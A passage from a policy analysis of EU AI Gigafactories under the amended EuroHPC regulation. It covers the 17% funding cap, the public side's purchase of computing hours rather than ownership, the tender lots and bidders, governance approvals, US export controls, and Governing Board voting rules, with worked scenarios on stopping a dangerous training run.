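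Even an unlawful order might keep the start-up locked out for some time, because under Article 278 TFEU bringing a case does not suspend the decision. To regain access before the judgment, the start-up would need interim relief, and for that it would have to show that waiting would do it serious and irreparable harm. EU judges don't usually count a loss of money as irreparable, but they may if it threatens a company's survival, as it could for a small start-up with no other source of computing power. Without interim relief, the remaining seven months of its award would almost certainly run out before the judgment, and a win would leave it with a claim for compensation and a partly trained model that had fallen behind.

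## AI Gigafactories: who pays, who owns and what share the public gets

The Joint Undertaking pays up to half the cost of the largest AI Factory machines and owns them outright. At an AI Gigafactory, the EU can pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Under the tender now open, the Joint Undertaking will own none of that equipment and will buy computing hours instead.

### The 17% rule

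The Council of the European Union set the financial terms in Article 12b of the amended EuroHPC regulation. Under paragraph 5, the Union pays up to 17% of the capital expenditure on an AI gigafactory's computing infrastructure, or buys access time of equivalent value. One or more Participating States must at least match the Union's contribution. The consortium that builds the site pays the rest of the capital expenditure and all operating costs, such as electricity and staff.

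If the states match the Union exactly, the public side pays 34%. This is where the "up to 1/3" in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), preliminary and non-binding slides from June, comes from.

The percentage applies to the computing equipment, not the whole site. In EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rulebook for bidders, the equipment includes the AI chips and other processors, storage, the internal network, racks, the cooling and electrical parts that serve them, and the software needed to run it all. It excludes the building and land preparation. Suppose the equipment costs EUR 588 million and the building another EUR 300 million. Public payments of EUR 200 million would then cover 34% of the equipment but only about 23% of the total investment, which doesn't include running costs such as electricity.

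Some would-be bidders are unhappy about this gap, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays interviews by the news portal Reporter. Fakti.bg goes too far in claiming that public money covers only the chips, but is right that the real public share of a project will be well below 34%.

### Two routes in the law, one in the tender

Article 12b allows the Union to pay in two ways. Under the CAPEX route, it helps buy the machine. Under the off-take route, it commits in advance to buying access time, and the consortium finances the machine.

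| | CAPEX route | Off-take route |
|---|---|---|
| What the Union pays for | Up to 17% of the computing equipment | Access time worth up to 17% of the cost of the equipment |
| When it pays | At the start | In instalments, typically over five years |
| What the Joint Undertaking owns | The part that the Union's money paid for, for at least five years | Nothing |
| What happens at the end | The consortium can take over that part, and the Union gets access time equal to its remaining value | The purchase ends unless the contract extends it |

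Under the CAPEX route, the Joint Undertaking would have been a minority owner of a machine that someone else ran. This is a much weaker position than it has at JUPITER, but still a property right. It would have lasted at least five years from the start of operations, and longer after a substantial upgrade. If the parties had decided to scrap the machine instead of transferring it, the consortium would also have paid for that. Paragraph 12 covers only the part funded by the Union and leaves ownership of the state-funded part to the Hosting Agreement, the contract between the Joint Undertaking and the consortium.

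The Joint Undertaking originally planned to offer both routes. In answers to questions published when it still hoped to open the call in February 2026, it said that bidders would choose between them and that the choice would not affect their evaluation. By June, the slides described only the purchase of access time. Under the July specifications, which are the official terms, the Union contributes through periodic payments at a pre-agreed price. The specifications limit the public role to that of a "strategic anchor customer", a large early buyer whose commitment makes it easier for the consortium to raise money.

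The public side starts paying only when the site is ready to operate and has passed a technical audit, so if construction fails, the consortium and its lenders bear most of the loss. The disadvantage is that the Joint Undertaking never owns any of the chips.

The CAPEX route remains in the regulation, and a later call could use it. An AI Factory that grows into a gigafactory is a partial exception, because the Joint Undertaking still owns part of it and the Union's earlier payments count towards the 17%.

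### The two lots

The Joint Undertaking divided the tender into two lots, one for medium sites and one for large sites. It measures their size in H100-equivalents, which count AI chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. A newer chip counts as more than one, so a site with 75,000 H100-equivalents may contain far fewer physical chips.

| | Lot 1: medium sites | Lot 2: large sites |
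|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | EUR 100 million | EUR 200 million |
| EU money per site in phase 2 | Up to EUR 400 million, not yet available | Up to EUR 800 million, not yet available |
| Contract ceiling, EU and states together | EUR 1 billion | EUR 2 billion |

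The contract ceilings come from the June slides and are consistent with the July figures for the Union's share once the states' matching contribution is added. In each phase the Union pays the amount in the table or 17% of the equipment cost, whichever is lower.

A medium site in its first phase would be barely larger than JUPITER, which the Joint Undertaking counts as about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The sites would become three to four times as big only in phase 2. Only the first phase, about EUR 1 billion across all seven sites, falls under the current EU budget, which ends in 2027. The other EUR 4 billion, for phase 2, depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the EU has not yet adopted. The July specifications also make it conditional on the creation of a successor to the Joint Undertaking.

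The Commission's headline figure is over EUR 30 billion, made up of EUR 10 billion of public money and at least EUR 20 billion of private investment. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, compares this with the roughly EUR 1 billion that the EU has committed. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the same committed amount and says member states are expected to match it. That would bring firm public funding to about EUR 2 billion, or 7% of the headline figure. Planned public funding has already fallen once, from EUR 20 billion to EUR 10 billion, according to the Czech newspaper e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne. Česko zapojuje silné zbraně*.

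The main contract, called a framework contract, lasts 6.5 years. A consortium has up to 18 months after signing to start operating, and the public side then pays for five years. Once money for phase 2 is available, the consortium has up to 12 months to expand. If the parties sign in the middle of 2027, the site must open by the end of 2028, and payments would run until about the end of 2033, when the buyer, the Joint Undertaking, is due to close. If they sign later, the contract would outlast its buyer unless the EU extends the Joint Undertaking or sets up a successor.

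### How much of a machine the money buys

Paragraph 13 makes the public side's hours directly proportional to its money. Take a medium site in phase 1, with 25,000 chips of H100 performance and EUR 100 million from the Union:

Union's share = EUR 100 million ÷ cost of the computing equipment, up to a maximum of 17%

If the equipment costs EUR 588 million, the Union's EUR 100 million covers 17% of the price, equivalent to 4,250 chips. A host state that pays the same gets another 4,250, and the consortium has the other 16,500, or 66%. If the equipment costs EUR 1 billion, the Union's EUR 100 million covers 10%, equivalent to 2,500 chips. If the host state again pays the same, the public side has 20% and the consortium 80%.

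The public share can therefore fall but not rise as a site gets more expensive. A bidder may build far more than the minimum but gets no extra EU money for it. The scoring encourages bigger sites, where the public share is smaller, because the number of chips accounts for about an eighth of the final score.

By the same arithmetic, a medium site would need at least EUR 2.9 billion of computing equipment to receive the maximum of EUR 500 million from the Union over both phases, and a large site would need EUR 5.9 billion to receive its maximum of EUR 1 billion. The Joint Undertaking roughly estimates that developing, deploying and operating a gigafactory would cost at least EUR 4–5 billion, so a large site could easily receive less than its maximum.

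These calculations assume that the purchase buys a share of the machine. The Joint Undertaking originally planned it that way, and its early answers said the Union and the states would receive a percentage of total capacity over five years, whichever route the bidder chose. In the tender itself, bidders instead quote a price per chip per hour, and the public budget divided by that price gives the number of chip-hours bought. The price has to cover the consortium's electricity, staff, building and profit as well as the chips.

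The difference could be large. EUR 588 million spread over 25,000 chips and five years of continuous use comes to about EUR 0.54 per chip-hour. If the public side paid that price, EUR 100 million would indeed buy 17% of the machine. But one of the Joint Undertaking's invented scoring examples uses prices of EUR 2.50 and EUR 3.50 for two levels of service. At an average of EUR 3:

EUR 100 million ÷ EUR 3 ≈ 33 million chip-hours ≈ 760 chips running for five years

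That is 3% of the machine, or 6% with the state's matching purchase. Real bids may be cheaper, because the Joint Undertaking expects the usual discounts for big long-term customers. At EUR 1.50, the public side would have about 12%. The public side is therefore unlikely to get more than 34% from matched funding, and its true share will depend on prices that nobody outside the consortia has seen.

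The timing of the payments also affects their value. In its early answers, the Joint Undertaking planned to increase the instalments to cover the consortium's cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and investors expect while they wait. The July specifications only cap the purchase cost at 17%. If the cost of capital is 8% and the Union pays EUR 20 million at the end of each of five years, the payments are worth about EUR 80 million on the day the site opens. Without an adjustment, the Union pays less in present value than under the CAPEX route.

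### What kind of hours they are

A public buyer that has paid for the equivalent of 4,250 chips can't necessarily train a model on 4,250 chips, because the Joint Undertaking is buying a fixed mix of services, which it divides into layers. Layer 1 gives experts access to the hardware. Layer 2 adds a managed platform for developing models. Layer 3 provides ready-to-use AI models, mainly for public administrations and small companies.

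In the first contract for a medium site, half of the public time goes to layers 1 and 2, where developers train models, and half goes to layer 3. For large sites the split is 60/40. Buyers can deviate from either split by up to 10%, and later contracts can set a different mix. At the start, the Union would in practice have about 2,100 of its 4,250 chips for training and development, less than a fifth of its half of JUPITER.

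Public users also have no right to a large block of chips at one time. Their jobs run alongside those of the consortium's commercial customers. If the public side wants to train a very large model, the consortium has to provide the machines in a single allocation only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement.

Consortia that spread over several sites dilute the public share further. If all the sites are in one country, the Union buys time only at the largest, and the others may have no EU-purchased hours at all. If they are in different countries, the Union splits its money in proportion to the number of chips at each site. In the Joint Undertaking's example, a large project has 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another, so the first site gets EUR 160 million of the Union's EUR 200 million and the second gets EUR 40 million.

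### What the states have promised

Under the tender terms, the Joint Undertaking may not select a gigafactory from which to buy computing time unless the host state has firmly committed its share of the funding for phase 1. If the highest-ranked bid on a state's territory uses up that state's money, the next bid there can't win, however high its score. A national parliament can therefore block the public purchase at a site by refusing to vote the money.

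Eighteen member states had signed the joint procurement agreement by the time the call opened, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. They include the EU's five most populous members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland) but not the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria or Romania. The agreement lets the Joint Undertaking run the tender and sign the contracts in the name of all the buyers. A state that signs but doesn't host a site can still buy computing time at one.

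States can share the cost. Two of them could, for example, pay EUR 120 million and EUR 80 million towards a large site. If the states together promise more than the Union is paying, they normally reduce their contributions to match the Union's. They can still spend the excess on additional computing hours if they comply with the EU's State aid rules, which limit subsidies that distort competition. A rich host state could raise the public share above a third this way, though the additional hours would be national.

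At the beginning of December, it was still unclear how much each state would pay. The annex for national commitments in the July specifications was empty. According to the June slides, the states' figures were to be indicative at first and become binding six weeks before the deadline for bids. On 5 November the Joint Undertaking postponed the deadline for medium sites so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). If the six-week rule still applies, commitments for the medium sites will become binding on 24 December.

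### Deadlines and bidders

The original deadline for both lots was 12 November 2026. In October the Joint Undertaking moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to sources cited in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest in a tender of this size, because bidders have good reason to keep improving their offers until the end. But the Joint Undertaking then extended the deadline twice more. It gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027, and in late November it gave bidders for large sites until 30 December, to allow them more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

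The Commission still plans to announce the winners in early 2027. The June slides allowed about seven weeks for evaluation, so on that schedule the medium sites could not have a result before the end of March.

The Joint Undertaking keeps tenders confidential, so the names of likely bidders come from companies and the press. Until the deadlines pass, they are only candidates. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists several. AI Gigafactory Northern is an alliance of Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three smaller firms, and it plans sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The French telecoms groups Orange and Iliad belong to a consortium called AION. Deutsche Telekom was still considering a bid in November but had doubts about the economics.

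In Spain, the national government and the government of Catalonia have joined Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing to compete for a large site. In Germany, the construction group Hochtief has reportedly lost two partners, Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos. Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* attributes this to three insiders who spoke to the newspaper Handelsblatt. All three companies declined to comment.

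According to interviews relayed by Fakti.bg, bidders worry most that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, and next about the uncertain funding for phase 2. If they are right about demand, the public purchase may matter more than its size suggests, because a consortium with few other customers would find it hard to lose one that has promised to pay for five years. A site with enough private customers, however, would hardly need the public purchase. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague that will operate even if its gigafactory bid fails, e15 reported.

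### Why "publicly owned" is the wrong description

Under the current tender, the public buyers' purchase will not give them ownership of any gigafactory equipment. It will give them a contractual claim to computing hours, at most about a third of the total if the states only match the Union's contribution. Private partners and their customers will have the rest. People who call the gigafactories publicly owned are probably thinking of the AI Factories, which can fairly be described that way.

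Private partners can come from outside the EU if their country is on a list that includes the United States, Japan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Northern consortium, for example, includes the British cloud company Nscale. However, the company that leads the consortium, known as the coordinator, must be under EU control, and the organisation that hosts the site must be established in a member state.

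A public body can still own part of a gigafactory by investing in the consortium, as the Spanish and Catalan governments may do. Those governments would then hold the shares and any votes attached to them. The Joint Undertaking would be a customer in Spain too, with an option to buy more computing hours if the next EU budget provides the money. Its rights to object to other customers or to a change of owner come from the regulation and the contract, and do not depend on the share of hours it buys.

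## AI Gigafactories: what the public side can block

At each gigafactory, the Commission and the states that fund the site can block three kinds of decision: sensitive access agreements with customers from outside the EU, major changes to the site's structure or control, and a significant change in its purpose. These do not include an ordinary contract between the consortium and a European AI developer. The public side could interrupt such a developer's training run only if a clause in its own contract with the consortium allowed it.

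### Three decisions that need approval

Article 12b(18) of the amended EuroHPC regulation requires each gigafactory to have a public governance body, whose members represent the Commission and the Participating States that pay for that site. In EuroHPC JU's preliminary June slides, *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), the Commission has one representative and so does each national authority that buys computing time. The Joint Undertaking has no seat. The contract will set the body's working arrangements, including how it votes.

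The consortium needs the body's explicit approval before it signs an access agreement with an entity from a third country that "might raise concerns" about the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. A possible concern is enough to require approval, but the article doesn't define any of these terms or specify who decides whether an agreement is sensitive. The consortium sees each request first and earns money by accepting it, so it has a reason to treat doubtful cases as harmless.

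The consortium also needs approval for substantial changes to the site's legal and financial structure or control, if they affect the interests of the Union or the states. The regulation's examples are a change of ultimate owner, the relocation of critical assets outside the Union and a major financial restructuring. If a consortium ran out of money and its lenders wanted to take over the site, the governance body could refuse approval, so lenders may want its consent before they lend.

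A significant change in the site's strategic purpose also needs approval, but the regulation gives no examples of such a change. In the tender specifications, EuroHPC JU describes a gigafactory's primary mission as supporting the growth of the European AI ecosystem. A consortium would clearly need approval to mine cryptocurrency instead, but probably not to move some of its chips from training models to running finished ones, because the regulation defines a gigafactory as a facility for both.

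The list is aimed at foreign influence more than at dangerous AI. According to a note by the Council of the EU, the member states tightened the safeguards on consortium members from non-participating states while negotiating the regulation in 2025. The body can use all three approvals to stop the consortium from doing something new, but not to make it end something it already does, such as a training run for an existing customer.

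### The consortium's autonomy and the Union's control

The approvals apply "without prejudice to" the consortium's "management and operational autonomy". The consortium therefore decides which European customers to accept, what to charge them and when their jobs run. If the governance body told it to cancel a European customer's job, the consortium could cite this clause and refuse.

The Commission could answer that Article 12b(17)(b) requires the Hosting Agreement to ensure "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" of the gigafactory by the Union, to safeguard the same strategic assets, interests, autonomy and security. Control goes further than scrutiny, and paragraph 17 doesn't mention the consortium's autonomy. On this reading, the contract can give the Union powers beyond the three approvals.

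The Commission's reading is partly plausible. A court would probably read the two paragraphs together, so a clause that let the Union choose the consortium's customers would conflict with the autonomy that paragraph 18 preserves. A clause that let the Union suspend a customer whose model threatened the electricity grid, for example, would be much more likely to be upheld, because it would serve the Union's security without interfering in the consortium's ordinary business.

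Either way, paragraph 17 only instructs the people who draft the contract. It doesn't give any official the power to stop a computing job. If the drafters wrote a narrow clause, the Union's control is limited to what that clause covers.

### What is known about the framework contract

For gigafactories, the Hosting Agreement is a framework contract. EuroHPC JU annexed a model of it to the tender, and a consortium that submits a bid accepts its terms. The specifications include only a title page for the model contract, but their chapter on sovereignty, the June slides and the regulation show several of the safeguards it should contain.

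| Safeguard | Where it appears | Does it reach private customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of users | July specifications | Yes, at the whole site |
| Approval of sensitive third-country access | Regulation and July specifications | Yes, if they come from outside the EU |
| Monitoring of the types of users | July specifications | Yes, but the governance body can only suggest improvements |
| Compliance with US restrictions on US chips | June slides, preliminary | Possibly, depending on the US rule |
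| Ban on moving chips without public agreement | June slides, preliminary | No, it covers the consortium's hardware |
| Yearly audit report | Regulation | No, it covers the Union's hours |
| Termination | July specifications and June slides | Not directly, because it ends the public purchase |

User screening comes closest to a control over private jobs. The site must check every request for computing time, including time that the public side didn't buy. But bidders design the screening and evaluators score the design, so the rules may differ between sites. The stated aim is to check whether users meet the eligibility conditions, which mostly concern where they come from. The sovereignty chapter has no test of what a customer's model can do.

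The governance body will regularly monitor the types of users at the site and how the consortium screens them. If it finds the screening too weak, it "may suggest" additional measures. Under the June outline, it can also request information about planned changes to the consortium's legal, financial, technical or ownership situation. This would help it notice that a developer has rented half the site, but not that the developer's model has become dangerous.

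According to the June slides, the consortium must use the processors it buys only to build that particular gigafactory, and can't transfer them without the explicit agreement of the Joint Undertaking and the states that buy computing time. This is stricter than the regulation, which requires approval for relocating critical assets only when they leave the Union. The clause would also stop a consortium from moving chips between two data centres in Spain without that agreement. It gives the public side a say over machines it doesn't own, but it doesn't restrict who uses them, and a customer can log in from anywhere.

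The public side learns little about private customers from the audits. The technical audits, one for each phase, check that the site is ready, and the hosting entity's yearly audit report covers what users did with the Union's hours. Neither is designed to examine the jobs that run on the consortium's own hours.

Neither the sovereignty chapter nor the June outline mentions a right to suspend a private customer's job or a step-in right, which would let the public side take over running the site in an emergency. The contract may still contain such clauses. The June list of the governance body's tasks ends in an ellipsis, and the specifications refer to the contract's Article I.18, on third-country access, without quoting it. But a step-in right would fit badly with the rest of the tender, because the hosting entity's or coordinator's own staff must run the critical services and the Joint Undertaking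 describes the public side as a customer.

If the contract has no suspension clause, the easiest time to add one is before the bids arrive. EuroHPC JU announced on 5 November that its changes to the deadlines did not affect the content of the call documents. EU procurement rules restrict substantial changes to a signed contract, and the consortium would have to agree to any new clause and would probably want something in return.

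### Large cloud companies as anchor customers

The public side won't be the only anchor customer. A consortium can also sign up hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the largest cloud data centres, or smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The Joint Undertaking accepts this because such customers can fill a new site quickly and make it profitable, particularly in phase 1.

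Under the July specifications, an anchor customer may keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity it rents and the services it sells. A cloud company could therefore run its own software on a block of chips and rent those chips to its customers. Its services don't have to meet the sovereignty and data-residency conditions that apply to the rest of the site, so its customers' data, including the saved weights of a half-trained model, could be stored on a server in Virginia.

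The EuroHPC JU specifications extend the supervision and screening of "final end-users" to the whole site "without exception", explicitly including capacity that hyperscalers manage or sell. A cloud company therefore can't use its autonomy to let in a user whom the consortium would have to reject.

It is less clear how the screening would work, because the consortium has the duty to screen but the cloud company knows who its customers are. The consortium's contract with the cloud company would have to require the company to hand over customers' names or do the checks itself. The term "final end-users" is also ambiguous, but it presumably means organisations that rent computing power. If a company uses the chips to run a chatbot, its end users might be millions of private individuals, and nobody is likely to screen them all.

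Stopping a job would also take an extra step on a cloud company's block of chips. The consortium's staff might be able to cut the power or the network to the whole block, but they would need the cloud company's help to stop one customer and leave the others running. At a site without anchor customers, the staff could disable the developer's account themselves.

### American conditions on American chips

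The US government also has leverage over these machines because, as Stan noted when the tender opened, the chips will still come from the United States. To secure the supply, the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American manufacturers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, an announcement of the tender. Such letters don't normally oblige anyone to deliver.

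American export controls can still apply to a chip after it leaves the country, so the US government can restrict who buys, resells or uses it abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to 17 of the 27 EU member states. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

That August, in a joint statement on trade with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least USD 40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with the American ones, to keep the technology from reaching "destinations of concern". The United States said it would try to make exports easier once those requirements were in place. The statement is a political commitment and not a treaty.

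Under the June slides, part of that commitment would become a contractual duty. A consortium that buys American processors would have to take measures to guarantee compliance with "any restrictions imposed by the USA" on their use by the gigafactory. The wording isn't limited to restrictions in force on a particular date, so it would presumably cover later ones too.

If Washington prohibited anyone abroad from using its most advanced chips to train models above a certain size without a licence, the consortium would have to turn away European customers who wanted to train such models. If it accepted them, it would risk American penalties and break its contract with the Joint Undertaking. This clause could therefore make an American limit on large training runs binding under the EU's own contract. Neither the slides nor the sovereignty chapter describes a clause that would let the EU set such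 a limit itself.

The clause is also hard to reconcile with the July specifications, under which the site's core infrastructure should be immune from interference through "non-EU extraterritorial laws". American export controls are an example of such laws. The rule on data avoids the conflict because it excludes only the legal demands of *ineligible* third countries, and the United States is eligible. The sovereignty chapter doesn't repeat the June clause on American chips, so the Joint Undertaking may have changed or dropped it in the final contract. Export controls would apply to the chips with or without the clause, which matters mainly because it would let the Joint Undertaking enforce them too.

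The US government can restrict the supply of new chips, spare parts and software updates, and penalise companies that do business in the United States, but it can't order a host's staff in Finland or Spain to switch off a machine. Its leverage is probably strongest when a site wants to expand from 25,000 to 75,000 chips, and weaker once the chips are installed. European processors could reduce this dependence, but the specifications only encourage bidders to consider them by phase 2.

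### A European company trains a dangerous model

Suppose a company in Milan rents 10,000 chips at a medium-sized gigafactory for three months. It pays the consortium directly and uses none of the public hours. After six weeks, its researchers find that the model gives detailed help with making biological weapons, and the Commission wants the run to stop.

None of the three approvals applies, because the company is from the EU, it isn't buying the site, and a gigafactory exists to train large models. The company would also pass a screening that checks where customers come from. The Commission's best legal argument would be the Union's security under Article 12b(17)(b). But it could only request action unless the framework contract included a clause that puts this into practice, such as a right to demand the suspension of a user who endangers public security.

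The consortium might agree, since few companies want to be known for hosting such a model. If it refused, the public side would have little financial pressure to apply in phase 1. The June slides provide for quarterly payments for services already delivered. At a medium site, the Union and the states together pay EUR 200 million over five years, or about EUR 10 million a quarter. At the illustrative price of EUR 3 per chip-hour, the Milan company would pay:

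10,000 chips × 2,190 hours × EUR 3 ≈ EUR 66 million

The consortium would earn over six times as much from this customer as from the public side in the same quarter, and three times as much even at half the price. The public side also couldn't withhold payment for hours it had received unless the contract allowed it.

Phase 2 offers more leverage, because a medium site could receive up to another EUR 800 million from the Union and the states. The expansion depends on whether the consortium has met its obligations under the contract. A consortium that wants that money would be reluctant to ignore the Commission, although hosting the Milan company may not breach any of those obligations.

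### An American laboratory rents capacity

The regulation requires users from outside the Union to meet the same eligibility conditions as consortium members. The July list of eligible countries includes the United States but not China, so an AI laboratory in California could pass this stage, while a Chinese one would fail. The Joint Undertaking can still change the list before the bids are due.

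The governance body can then block the American laboratory's contract if the contract might raise concerns about the Union's strategic interests. It would have a reasonable case, because the sites are supposed to make Europe less dependent on American AI, and a laboratory that took 10,000 chips would leave fewer for European developers. The body could also refuse if it considered the laboratory's safety precautions poor and saw a risk to the Union's security. This is the public side's clearest power to withhold private hours at a gigafactory, and it applies before any training starts.

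The laboratory might avoid the approval by signing through a subsidiary in Dublin. Article 12b(18) covers "entities from third countries", and it is unclear whether an American-owned company established in Ireland counts as one. Elsewhere in the regulation, the Council of the European Union expressly mentions foreign-controlled companies, so the laboratory's lawyers could argue that it would have done so here if it had meant to include them. The governance body could reply that the rule is meant to protect the Union from foreign influence, which doesn't depend on where a subsidiary is established. A definition in the framework contract would settle the question.

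Renting through an American cloud company that is already an anchor customer would be a less effective way around the rule, because the specifications also apply end-user screening to that capacity. The laboratory's request should still reach the governance body if it raises concerns.

The regulation requires the body to approve the contract in advance but gives it no right to withdraw that approval. If the laboratory's model turned out to be dangerous three months after approval, the public side would be in much the same position as with the Milan company. The body could therefore approve the contract on conditions, for example that the laboratory shares its safety tests and accepts a pause if they go badly. The regulation doesn't mention conditional approval, but a body that can refuse a contract can presumably also set conditions for approving it.

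### One developer takes over the site

A consortium with few customers might be tempted to give all of its private hours to one AI developer. At a medium site in phase 1, that would give the developer the use of at least 16,500 chips. The public hours wouldn't be affected, because the consortium has already sold them.

The developer's nationality matters less here than in the other two cases, since the governance body must approve a significant change in strategic purpose whoever benefits. The consortium's winning bid would be the best evidence of the original purpose. The specifications allow a site to start with a limited customer base, but bidders are expected to present a "time-bound strategy" for opening it to the wider European AI ecosystem. A one-year contract with a single developer at the start could therefore be within the plan, but a contract for all the private hours until 2033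 would look like a new purpose, and the body could refuse it.

The deal might also amount to a change of control. For the tender, the Joint Undertaking defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence, which can come from shares, veto rights, board seats, or commercial and financial links. A developer that provided nearly all of a site's income and had paid years in advance might have such influence without owning any shares. If the developer came from an ineligible country, the Joint Undertaking might have to terminate the contract. If the developer was American, the consortium could still lose its eligibility, because its lead company must remain under EU control throughout the contract.

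If the consortium went ahead without approval, the public side could take it to the EU courts, which have exclusive jurisdiction over the framework contract according to the June slides. It could presumably also terminate the contract for breach, but this would be a poor way to stop the developer. The Union and the states would stop paying and lose their computing hours, while the consortium would keep the building, the chips and its main customer. The ban on moving chips, the user screening and any other duties under the contract would probably lapse too, unless they were written to survive termination.

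## Who can give the order, and how fast

The Commission can block any decision of the Joint Undertaking's Governing Board, but it can't pass one alone. It casts the Union's votes, exactly half of the total, and every decision also needs votes from the states. Anyone who wants the Joint Undertaking to withhold computing time must therefore win over enough states, or find an existing rule that the Executive Director can enforce without a vote.

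### How the Board counts votes

Under Article 6 of the 2021 Statutes, Board members must seek consensus and vote only if they can't reach it. The Commission must cast the Union's 50% of the votes as a single block. The Participating States hold the other 50%, and how it is divided among them depends on the decision.

| Decision | Who shares the states' 50% | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for Union hours on EuroHPC supercomputers; appointing or dismissing the Executive Director; any task the Statutes give to nobody else | All 39 states, equally | The Union and 20 states |
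| Selecting the host of a supercomputer | The 27 member states | The Union and 15 member states with 65% of the population |
| Buying, transferring, selling or decommissioning one supercomputer | The states that paid for it, in proportion | 75% of all votes |
| Conditions for Union hours at gigafactories; selecting the consortia | The 27 member states | The Union and 15 member states with 65% of the population |
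| Decisions related to one gigafactory's public governance body | The states that fund it, in proportion | 75% of all votes |

The Council of the European Union added the two gigafactory rules in January 2026.

Under the general rule for supercomputers, the 39 states split 50% of the votes equally, so each holds about 1.3% and Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. The 12 non-EU members, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, vote too. If the Commission proposed a compulsory testing plan for applicants who want more than a million GPU hours, it would need the support of 20 states to apply the plan to the AI Factory machines. Before Canada joined in October, it would have needed 19.

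Applying the same condition to the gigafactories would take a separate vote by the member states alone. Thirteen of them could block it, and so could a smaller group with more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy could block it together, because they have nearly half of that population and the Statutes, unlike the Council's rules, do not require a blocking minority to include at least four states. The testing plan could then become compulsory on JUPITER but be rejected for the much larger gigafactories.

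Under the Statutes, the thresholds are based on all the states, whether or not they attend, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 25 of the 39 representatives attended a hastily called meeting, 20 of those 25 would have to agree to a new access condition.

The 2021 rules predate AI-optimised supercomputers, but the Board has applied them to these machines. Its 2024 decision approving the model Hosting Agreements for the AI Factories, published by EuroHPC JU, cited the power to select hosts. Adding a safety clause to those model agreements would presumably need the same majority, and the non-EU states would have no vote on it. Hosts that have already signed would also have to agree to change their contracts.

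Article 7 lists the Board's tasks, and neither suspending a user nor closing a machine for a few days is among them. Both would fall under the general rule unless the Director can handle them. Germany paid the other half of JUPITER's cost and holds half of the votes on decommissioning it, so the Commission can't scrap the machine without German consent. But in a vote on closing it for a week, Germany would have one vote among 39 and could lose. Even then, the Board couldn't take away Germany's own hours on the machine.

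### Votes over a single gigafactory

For decisions related to a gigafactory's governance body, only the Union and the states that fund that site have votes. A decision passes if:

Union's 50% + votes of the funding states that agree ≥ 75%

The agreeing states must therefore account for at least half of the money the states have committed. Each state's voting weight is based on its commitment until the contract for computing hours expires.

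| States funding the site | Their votes | Who can pass a decision with the Union |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 50% | That state (100%) |
| Two states, paying EUR 120 million and EUR 80 million | 30% and 20% | The larger payer (80%), but not the smaller (70%) |
| Two states paying the same | 25% each | Either state (75%) |
| Four states paying the same | 12.5% each | Any two (75%) |

When only one state funds a site, neither the EU nor that state can act alone. This is the most likely arrangement at a site in a single country, and it gives the government that wanted the gigafactory a veto over measures against it. At the site where two states pay unequal shares, only the larger payer has that veto.

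A state can't get more than half of the votes by paying more. If a single host state paid EUR 300 million and the Union EUR 200 million, each would still hold 50%. A state that pays more can outweigh the other states but not the Commission. The states together never have more than half of the votes, so they can't pass anything against the Commission.

### How the governance body itself would vote

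The 75% rule applies to the Governing Board, but it is less clear whether it also applies inside the public governance body, which must approve a gigafactory's sensitive agreements with foreign customers, among other things. Under the Statutes, the Board makes decisions "related to" the body. That could mean only setting it up and choosing its members, or it could include deciding the cases that come before it. The regulation leaves the body's working arrangements to each Hosting Agreement, so two gigafactories could have different voting rules.

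The same people would be voting either way, but the result could change with the method of counting. Take the site where two states pay EUR 120 million and EUR 80 million, and suppose the contract gave each representative one vote:

| Who agrees | Weighted as in the Board | One vote each, simple majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission and larger payer | Passes (80%) | Passes (2 of 3) | Fails |
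| Commission and smaller payer | Fails (70%) | Passes (2 of 3) | Fails |
| Both states, without the Commission | Fails (50%) | Passes (2 of 3) | Fails |

The Commission would lose its veto under a simple majority, so it would probably resist such a clause. Member states have also worried about the wording of the Hosting Agreement. In a statement attached to the adoption of the 2026 regulation, France, Germany, Poland, Spain and six others complained that they had not seen the draft, although they would have to make binding commitments within weeks. The ten states still backed the regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure* (2026) reproduces their statement.

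A stricter voting rule makes it easier for the body to block a new customer but harder to stop an existing one. The body's approval has to be explicit, so silence or a tied vote doesn't count as consent. If the Commission and the only funding state disagreed about accepting an American laboratory, the consortium couldn't sign the contract, but if they disagreed about interrupting a training run, the run would continue even if the contract allowed them to interrupt it.

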